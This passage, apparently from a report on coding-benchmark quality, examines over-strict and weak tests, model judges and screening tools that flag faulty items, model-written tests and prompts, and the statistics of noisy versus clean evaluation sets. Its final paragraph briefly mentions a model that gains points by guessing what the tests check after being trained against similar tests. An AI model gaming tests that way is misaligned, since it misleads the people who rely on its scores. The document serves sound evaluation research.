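The filter tries only two programs, the old code and the reference, so it shows nothing about how the tests treat any other solution. Take the invented project whose `largest_even` function returned 0 for a list of negative numbers, and suppose its developer had added this test with the repair:

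```python
assert largest_even(nums=[-4, -3, -2]) == -2
```

The old code fails this test and the repaired code passes, so the filter keeps the item. But the test rejects the sorting program because it names its input `values`. It also accepts a program that returns `max(nums)`, because the largest number in this list is even. The project's older test, which expects 8 from `[3, 8, 5, 2]`, doesn't catch that program either. The item produces a false reject and a false accept, and the filter can't detect either.

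### Asking models whether the tests are fair

The two models that Aggarwal and Hu used to find over-strict tests were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model reads an item's prompt and tests, but not the repository or the gold patch. It then judges whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and gives a score from 1 to 4. The examples come from the models' instructions:

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
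|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the prompt describes, almost word for word | The prompt says `q.clear()` leaves items in a queue, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The prompt says 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The prompt asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message |
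| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The prompt says that saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects "?" |

The lower of the two scores counts, and a 3 or 4 flags the item as over-strict, so both models have to object.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on 206 items whose answers were already known, which they had held back while developing the instructions. People had found the tests too strict in 112 of them. Of these, 67 were SWE-bench items whose tests OpenAI's annotators had unanimously objected to. The other 45 came from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a partly repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro that is separate from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Its builders collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. All three annotators had approved the remaining 94 held-out items, and nearly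 all the top 30 submissions had solved them, using different code.

The judges flagged 100 of the 112 over-strict items (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). They caught 97% of the over-strict SWE-bench items but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer prompts include more of what the tests check. Adding GPT as a second judge did not change the totals Claude got alone. GPT alone caught 94% of the over-strict items but also flagged 18% of the sound ones.

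These results are good, but they come from clear cases. The judges agree less about borderline items, which are common in real benchmarks. Their kappa was 0.82 on the held-out items but 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified, where they flagged 117 of the 500 items (23%). If the 4% false-flag rate also held there, about 16 of those flags would be wrong.

The judges flagged 258 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro items (35%) for over-strict tests, but nobody has a set of Pro items known to be sound, so the rate of false flags is unknown. SWE-Bench Pro Verified repaired only 75 items for this fault, though that is a minimum because it started from public reports. Dan and colleagues listed 141 items whose tests require something the prompt doesn't state. Much of the remaining difference probably depends on how strict the standard is, since 143 of the 258 flagged items scored only 3.

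### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by experiment. They collected 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions for 108 of the flagged Verified items. All had passed the regression tests and failed only tests of the requested change. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests wherever they went beyond the prompt. The researchers used the new tests only if the old code still failed them, and if the gold patch and the patches accepted by the original tests passed. Claude produced usable tests for 93 items and left the other 15 unchanged. With the new tests, 61% of the 2,186 patches passed.

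In one of these items, the task is to restore a length limit on the username box of a Django login form. The original test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255. Many patches stored the text "255" instead, which produces the same web page. The loosened test checks the page, and 22 of 23 patches passed it.

Any easier test lets more programs pass, so the 61% alone doesn't prove that the original tests were unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore ran a control on 79 items that neither judge had flagged, with 417 failed patches. They told Claude that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway, and 29% of the patches then passed. The 32-point gap between the two pass rates has a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 50 points, so the flags seem to identify tests that reject correct code.

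The 29% is also a reason to be cautious about automatic repairs. Five items accounted for 96 of the 120 patches that passed in the control. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches for each. In four of the five items, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered, so Claude's repair had weakened a sound test. The researchers' safeguards couldn't prevent this because, like an execution filter, they try only programs whose verdict is already known.

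Repairs to flagged items can also go too far. One issue calls for the code checker pylint to store its data in a specific standard folder. The original test requires a different folder, which is unfair. The loosened test accepts almost any full path that mentions pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. All 30 patches that had failed the original test passed the loosened one, but that result doesn't show how many of them deserved to pass.

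Counting every newly accepted patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved items to each submission's total, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit. Weak tests inflate scores, and the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* lowered them by about 15 points on average. Repairing only the over-strict tests could therefore make the scores less accurate.

Deleting the flagged items avoids weak repairs but makes the benchmark easier. The judges flagged 26 of the 45 Verified items that annotators expected to take more than an hour, so deleting all flagged items would reduce the share of these long tasks from 9% to 5%.

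### How often other screeners are wrong

SPICE, an earlier tool, uses a model to fill in the rating form that OpenAI's developers used for SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu report that its ratings matched the annotators' majority rating on 87.3% of 110 tasks for prompt clarity and 68.5% for the tests. Agreement rates can be misleading when faults are rare. If 6% of prompts are unclear, a tool that never flags anything is right 94% of the time.

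It is more useful to know how many faults a tool finds and how many false alarms it raises. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* compares SPICE with a new tool, ExLabel, which keeps notes on items that people have already labelled and consults the relevant ones. The human labels come from SWE-bench and from Multi-SWE-bench, a similar set in seven other languages. These counts follow from the published rates for both tools running on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

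| What the tool judged | Faulty, according to people | SPICE: faults found | SPICE: false alarms | ExLabel: faults found | ExLabel: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Python | 18 of 300 | 18 | 81 | 11 | 7 |
| Prompts, other languages | 26 of 573 | 19 | 243 | 9 | 32 |
| Tests, Python | 56 of 165 | 50 | 26 | 52 | 23 |
| Tests, other languages | 62 of 348 | 43 | 136 | 37 | 86 |

SPICE and ExLabel both did reasonably well on Python tests, where faults are common. On prompts in other languages, 243 of SPICE's 262 flags were wrong. ExLabel raised far fewer false alarms there but missed 17 of the 26 faulty prompts. ExLabel had an advantage because it was trained on other labels from the same two collections.

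False alarms matter less in training data. From 5,000 scraped training tasks, SPICE discarded 4,124 and ExLabel 3,276. A small model trained on successful attempts at the tasks ExLabel kept solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% after training on successful attempts from the full 5,000. Even with SPICE's larger cut, the model solved 57.6%, slightly more than with no screening.

The human labels aren't fully reliable either. Before the comparison, two of the researchers reviewed 981 Python items on which all three annotators had agreed about the tests. They removed 148, largely because the annotators had approved tests that require an exact error message the prompt doesn't give. A tool trained on such labels can learn to make the same mistake. Access to the repository doesn't necessarily help. In one Django item, two coding agents approved a test for an exact warning because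 other tests in the project also check exact warnings, but a programmer couldn't work out the new warning's wording from that convention.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, looked for a different problem, pull requests that don't match their issues. Their tool reads the developers' discussions and searches for later pull requests, so it can detect when a gold patch needed repairs. For example, one gold patch in SymPy introduced random test failures that the developers later had to fix. Nobody could learn this from the prompt and tests alone. The researchers read the 500 Verified items by hand and found mismatches in 68 (13.6%), including 30 with a defective or incomplete gold patch. Not all of these items are unfair, since the tests for an incomplete fix may still accept a complete one.

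Two annotators labelled 2,438 tasks from SWE-Gym and 300 from SWE-bench Multilingual to test the tool. Its best versions were about 92% accurate on both sets. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the best version found 92% of the mismatches, and 78% of its flags were correct. The researchers also found 78 suspected mismatches in open pull requests and reported them to the projects' developers, who responded to 17 and confirmed 16.

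Wang and colleagues labelled only one Verified item, from Astropy, as requiring an exact value that the issue doesn't mention. That count is certainly too low, because Aggarwal and Hu describe another, from Django. Its issue specifies only that a very large year should not crash a date field, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0".

PAIChecker and SPICE also flag largely different tasks. Of the 644 tasks that both tools checked, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, but they agreed on only 78. If each tool had flagged the same number of tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 62. Passing one screener is therefore little evidence that a task would pass the other.

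The broadest of these tools is Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses an agent to inspect a task's instructions, environment and grader (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). Across 168 benchmarks, it reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks, and in 14.1% of coding tasks. The best check on its accuracy comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose maintainers had fixed 21 faults without seeing the audit. The tool identified 14 of these and partly identified three more. Of its 24 findings, 58% matched a fix exactly, though some of the others were real faults the maintainers hadn't yet fixed.

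An automatic auditor's finding should count only if it matches the task's actual fault. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, a test of such auditors, which found that counting any flag on a faulty task as a success can overstate detection by up to 54 percentage points. An auditor may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason, and a builder who follows its advice would leave the real fault in place.

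These error rates are too high for software to certify items by itself, but it can find faults that people miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that one tool found 12 defects in a scientific benchmark that people had already reviewed, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them. Software is also cheap enough to use for choosing which items people should read, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu's judges cost about 7 cents per item. If people read only the items these judges flagged in SWE-Bench Pro, they would do about two thirds less work but would probably miss at least a fifth of the over-strict tests.

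### When models write the tests and prompts

Builders can also use models to replace the scraped parts of an item. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on the largest scale so far, turning 6 million pull requests into 100,000 items from 5,200 repositories. Many projects had few tests, and many pull requests had no useful description. One agent set up each environment, a second wrote tests and a third wrote the prompt. An execution filter then removed items that didn't work.

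Four senior PhD students recruited by the team checked 100 random items and judged 94 valid, with a correct environment, tests and prompt. The 95% confidence interval is 88% to 97%, so the whole set probably has between 3,000 and 12,000 invalid items. A 94% validity rate would be excellent for scraped material, but reviewers easily miss over-strict tests, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.

In *SciCodePile*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller set of 200 Python functions from scientific repositories. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions and GPT-5.3-Codex the tests, and the researchers kept an item if the reference code ran and passed the tests. Two reviewers with expertise in scientific computing examined 40 items and found no faults in 34 (85%). The other six had minor faults, such as missing edge cases, even though the team had reviewed all 200 items by hand.

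The reviewers asked whether the tests covered the prompt, whether the reference solution passed and whether everything ran. These questions don't cover whether a different correct solution would pass. In this set it might not, because the builders replaced outside libraries with simple stand-ins, and a solution that calls a function missing from the stand-in would crash. The best model solved only 12.3% of the items, which is low for self-contained functions, and tests that reject correct solutions may be part of the reason.

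A model that writes a prompt without seeing the tests may leave out something they need. Ding found unstated names or paths in a third or more of the tasks whose prompts were release notes or model-written summaries. Models can also invent details. Sun and colleagues had two people check 50 function descriptions that GPT-5 had written and another model had screened, and 6% still contained invented content.

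Zhao and colleagues therefore give the tests to the model that writes the prompt. The prompt must name any new function that the tests call, but must not reveal how to write the fix. It can be hard to do both, since the name of a required function is also a hint about the solution. Pull request descriptions add to the risk because developers often write them after finishing the fix, so a model that paraphrases one may reveal the solution.

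A prompt written to match the tests also repeats their mistakes. For example, a model told to make the prompt agree with the faulty test in the Flipt item might write a prompt that specifies the wrong answer. The prompt, the tests and the gold patch would then agree, so comparing them could no longer expose the bug.

Having models attempt the items gives a more independent check. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes this process for BOBA-Bench, a set of 5,600 programming requests. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each prompt from the developers' tests. Two models that couldn't see the tests then tried every request and together solved 78%. The researchers checked the rest for behaviour that the tests require but the prompt omits, and either rewrote the prompt or kept it as hard but fair. Models from three different families then compared each prompt with its tests,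 and revisions continued until all three accepted the same text. When coding agents later attempted the requests one at a time, they completed about 95%, so few of the prompts can lack anything essential. However, weak tests and prompts that give away the solution would also raise that figure.

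## How many noisy items are worth one clean item

Screening removes only some of the errors in a scraped set, so a builder with a limited budget has to choose between many items with some wrong verdicts and fewer items with correct ones. If the grader's errors affect every model equally, a short calculation gives the number of noisy items worth one clean item, and that number is lower than one might expect. But if the errors affect models differently, even an unlimited number of noisy items may not be enough.

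### When errors affect all models equally

As before, let p be the share of items that a model truly solves, a the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts and b the share of correct ones that it rejects. The expected score is then

$$s = a + p(1-a-b).$$

If a grader passes a fraction a of wrong solutions and fails a fraction b of correct ones, a perfect model scores 1 − b, and the true gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, true scores of 60% and 70% appear as 50% and 57.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes direction at a true score of a/(a + b), so this grader overrates models whose true score is below 20%.

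Anyone who knows a and b can reverse the distortion by calculating (s − a)/(1 − a − b). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders that are language models. The division also magnifies random error. The variance of the noisy score is s(1 − s)/n for n items, and the correction divides it by (1 − a − b)². Comparing the result with the variance for clean items, p(1 − p)/n, gives the value of one noisy item in clean items:

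$$w = \frac{(1-a-b)^2\,p(1-p)}{s(1-s)}.$$

In the example with p = 0.6, w is 0.5625 × 0.24 / 0.25 = 0.54. So 1,000 noisy items estimate the true score about as precisely as 540 clean ones, and one clean item is worth 1.85 noisy ones. The rate gets worse for stronger models:

| False accepts (a) | False rejects (b) | Noisy items per clean item, p = 0.6 | Noisy items per clean item, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
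| 5% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 30% | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 37% | 7.2 | 18.6 |

The last row uses the rates from the earlier illustration of Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro. Even at those rates, a scraped set could make up for its noise with size, since automatic collection easily yields seven times as many items as careful writing.

A larger test set doesn't help someone who wants to study a strong model's mistakes. If a model truly solves 98% of the items and the grader has the rates in the second row, 21.5% of the model's programs fail. Correct programs account for 19.6 of those 21.5 points, so a reader would have to go through about 11 failures to find one real mistake.

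This assumes that the builder knows a and b, that both are the same for every model, and that the items are independent. The assumption that error rates are the same across models is the most important, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

### When errors favour one model

Suppose two models each truly solve 70% of the items, and the grader accepts 5% of each model's incorrect programs (a = 0.05). The grader rejects 10% of the first model's correct programs and 25% of the second's, perhaps because the first has memorised some of the names that the tests require. The first model then scores 64.5% and the second 54%. The second would have to solve 85% of the items to match the first model's score.

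Adding more noisy items can make a false lead more convincing. With 100 items, the standard error of the gap (its typical random error) is about 7 points, so a careful reader would treat a 10.5-point lead as possible luck. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the same reader would take the false lead as real.

Researchers in other fields have corrected labels and re-scored the same answers, which gives direct evidence that corrections change some systems' scores more than others. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. One round of corrections raised language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but raised the scores of systems trained specifically for the task by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

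Such corrections often change scores more than rankings. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), accepting corrected image labels alongside the original ones raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting extra labels can only raise scores, so the increase is a generous estimate. The rankings before and after label correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that removing badly written multiple-choice questions moved some of ten models by up to two places, more than removing random questions did.

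In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller re-scored 34 image classifiers on ImageNet. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged but nearly reversed the ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned to imitate systematic labelling mistakes.

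Northcutt and colleagues' selection method may explain part of the reversal. They used predictions from another model, ResNet-50, to find suspicious labels, and this group included only images where people preferred ResNet-50's label, so it is unsurprising that ResNet-50 came second and its close relative came first. Still, they calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%. Audits have found higher fault rates than that in several code benchmarks, so a stable ranking on ImageNet is weak evidence that rankings on those benchmarks are reliable.

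A grader can even rank models in reverse order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions labelled by an imperfect model. Suppose every model under test answers correctly wherever those labels are correct. Then the models can differ only on questions with wrong labels, where each extra correct answer loses a point, so the best model scores lowest. A buggy reference solution has the same effect on code items if the tests take their expected outputs from it.

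Dorner and colleagues also calculate how accurate a grader must be to guarantee that it ranks two models correctly, without further assumptions. If it judges a share r of each model's answers correctly, the ranking is guaranteed only when the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% accuracy, the difference must exceed 10 percentage points. This is a worst case, and real graders' errors usually overlap between models, but we can tell very little from a grader's accuracy alone about whether it can separate two leading models.

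### The limits of small sets

Clean labels don't protect a small set from luck in the choice of items. The standard error is largest at a score of 50%, where it equals 0.5/√n:

| Test set | Items | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4.7 points | ±9.2 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 points | ±7.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| JuICe test set | 1,981 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |

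Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. These margins are approximate for the smaller sets because they rely on the central limit theorem, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using with fewer than a few hundred items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models item by item, which makes comparisons on a small test set more precise. The same items are usually hard for both models, so using the same items for both cancels much of the random variation in the gap between their scores. Suppose two models have true scores of 60% and 70%. If each is tested on a different set of 500 clean items, the standard error of the gap is 3.0 points. If both are tested on the same 500 items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.1 points.

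Repeated attempts at each item also reduce the variance of the average score, but only up to a limit. In an example where the probability of solving an item is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller finds that two attempts per item reduce the variance by a third and unlimited attempts reduce it by two thirds. If DeepSWE's 113 items were spread the same way, repeated attempts could never make them more precise than 339 items attempted once each.

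Even 500 items may be too few to rank the best systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of entries at the top of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 items, and found no statistically significant difference within any pair. Errors in the items make ranking harder. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the items in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, have errors. At that rate, the development set can't reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20, even assuming that corrections would affect each system independently.

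### Why items from one source count for less

Items from the same repository or course tend to be easy or hard for a model together, so each new one adds less information than an item from somewhere else. Statisticians describe the loss with the *design effect*,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items they are worth.

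Drawing many items from the same source can make a score much less precise. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school maths problems made by changing the details of a template, for which ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of a score from 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

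Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than tasks from the same template. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu measured a median ρ of about 0.035 across 129 submissions. Forty tasks from two randomly chosen repositories were worth about 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark, while 40 tasks from eight repositories were worth the full 40. Much of the correlation came from differences in difficulty, and ρ fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for them.

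Even a small correlation between items from the same repository matters when each repository supplies many items. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 items from 12 repositories, about 42 each, so a ρ of 0.035 gives a design effect of 2.4. For predicting performance on *other* projects, the 500 items are then worth at most about 206 independent ones, and fewer because the repositories' shares are so uneven. DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 repositories, so they are worth almost 113 independent ones. By this measure, SWE-bench Verified has less than twice as much information as DeepSWE, despite having more than four times as many items. This comparison matters only for generalising beyond the 12 projects.

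Neither Miller nor Qiu measured the correlation, ρ, for coursework. Data Science Problems has 1,119 problems from 306 notebooks. These would be worth about 1,020 independent problems if ρ were the same within notebooks as within repositories, but only about 480 if ρ were 0.5. For a series of questions about one dataset, ρ could plausibly be closer to 0.5.

### More items or more reviews of each

Builders who pay people to check labels also have to decide how many should check each item. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label each on more items is better for finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time. With one reviewer per item, the expected measured gap between the classifiers' accuracies is 0.6 times the real gap. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the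 time and raises that factor to 0.792, an improvement of 32%. Spending the same money on three times as many items improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 73% by reducing random error.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. But Homan, Korn and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is toxic, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024). They found that even five to ten responses per item were often too few.

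Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the choice between more items and more raters depends on what the benchmark measures. More items help if a model only has to match the majority's answer, and more raters help if it has to match the range of opinion. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. Whether a maintainer would merge a patch is closer to an opinion than whether a program returns the largest even number, which has one answer. A benchmark like FrontierCode therefore has more to gain from several reviewers per task.

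Dorner and Hardt list exceptions to their rule, and two are common in code benchmarks. The builder may want an accurate score as well as a ranking, or the items themselves may be expensive. In the example above, three reviews become the better purchase once obtaining an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one review. A repository task with a hand-built environment could easily cost more than that.

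Majority voting also poorly describes how people find unfair tests, because a single reader who thinks of a valid solution that the tests reject can show it to the others. If each reader has an even chance of finding such a fault, as assumed earlier, going from three readers to six raises the share of these faults found from 88% to 98%. Extra readers are therefore more useful for code items than the theorem implies, at least until the obvious faults are gone.

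### Combining a small clean sample with a large noisy one

Builders can combine both kinds of data by running the tests on a large set and having experts judge the model's programs on a small part of it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this. Suppose 50% of a model's programs pass the tests on 1,000 items. On another 100 items, experts judge 60 programs correct, but only 50 pass the tests. The tests scored the model 10 points too low on those 100 items, so the method adds 10 points to the large set's score, for an estimate of 60%.

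The gain in precision depends on how the analyst combines the data. The table continues the example, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 expert judgements alone | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 noisy items, with a and b estimated from the 100 judgements | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 noisy items plus the average difference on the 100 | 3.9 points |
| The same, with the best weighting of the two sources | 3.5 points |
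| 1,000 noisy items, with a and b known exactly | 2.1 points |

The second row uses the variance formula from Lee and colleagues. Estimating the error rates from a small sample adds so much uncertainty that the noisy items contribute nothing. The third and fourth rows use the formulas from Dorner and colleagues. With the best weighting, 100 expert judgements combined with the noisy items give about the same precision as 196 expert judgements alone.

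This saving is limited. Even with unlimited noisy items, the 100 judgements would be worth only 217, or 134 for a model that truly solves 90% of the items. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving cannot exceed a factor of two when a model judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with few clean labels, the weighted version of the method can also do worse than the clean labels alone, unless the noisy and clean verdicts are closely correlated. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of clean labels needed alongside a noisy pool of a given size, so a builder can check the plan beforehand.

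Lee and colleagues show that estimating a and b separately keeps the correction valid even when the checked programs include a different share of correct ones, as long as the error rates are the same. Measuring the rates once and applying them to every new model brings back the assumption that the rates are equal across models. Measuring them for each model avoids this, but estimating b to within 5 points takes about 250 correct programs per model, so each new model requires a good deal of expert work.

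### What the hours buy

Published figures for checking and writing items cover an enormous range:

| Work | Time or cost per item |
|---|---|
| Crowd worker checking an image label | 5 seconds |
| Expert checking an image label | 67 seconds |
| Two model judges checking a code item for over-strict tests | about 7 cents |
| Engineers ruling on suspected faults in SWE-Bench Pro | about 2 hours |
| People reviewing a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task | 3 hours on average |
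| Maintainers producing a FrontierCode task | more than 40 hours |

The image figures come from Northcutt and colleagues. The 2-hour figure is the 404 hours in Dan and colleagues' review divided by the 200 items that reached the engineers. The tasks differ, so the table offers only a rough comparison. The review times also exclude collecting the items and building their environments.

FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours. In 6,000 hours, reviewers could check 2,000 scraped items at three hours each. If the reviewed items still had known error rates of 5% and 20%, the standard error for a true score of 60% would be 1.5 points. With the 150 tasks, it would be 4.0 points even if every label were correct.

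The larger set could still produce the false 10.5-point gap from the earlier example. But on 150 clean items, two equally good models that each solve 70% of tasks can differ by about 10 points by chance, or about 7 when compared item by item. A clean set of this size therefore protects only modestly against unfair rankings, and the advantage becomes large only with several hundred clean items.

Experts can find more bad items in the same amount of time if they review the most suspicious ones first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious labels in multiple-choice and preference benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Code items may be harder to screen this way, because a task that every model fails can be either broken or difficult.

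These calculations suggest different budgets for different purposes:

| Purpose | Where to spend the money |
|---|---|
| Comparing versions of one model during development | Thousands of automatically screened items from many projects, with people reading only the flagged ones |
| Ranking models from different developers | Several hundred items from many sources, with several readers looking for unfair tests |
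| Estimating the share of tasks a model really solves | A large noisy set, plus expert judgements of at least 100 of that model's own programs |
| Finding a strong model's remaining mistakes | A small set with the cleanest possible labels, and time to read every failure |
| Predicting whether maintainers would accept a patch | Fewer tasks, with several maintainers judging each |

Noisy items suit development work because successive versions of a model usually write similar code, so the grader's errors should affect them similarly. This stops being true if developers train the model against the same kind of tests. A new version may then gain points just by guessing what the tests check.
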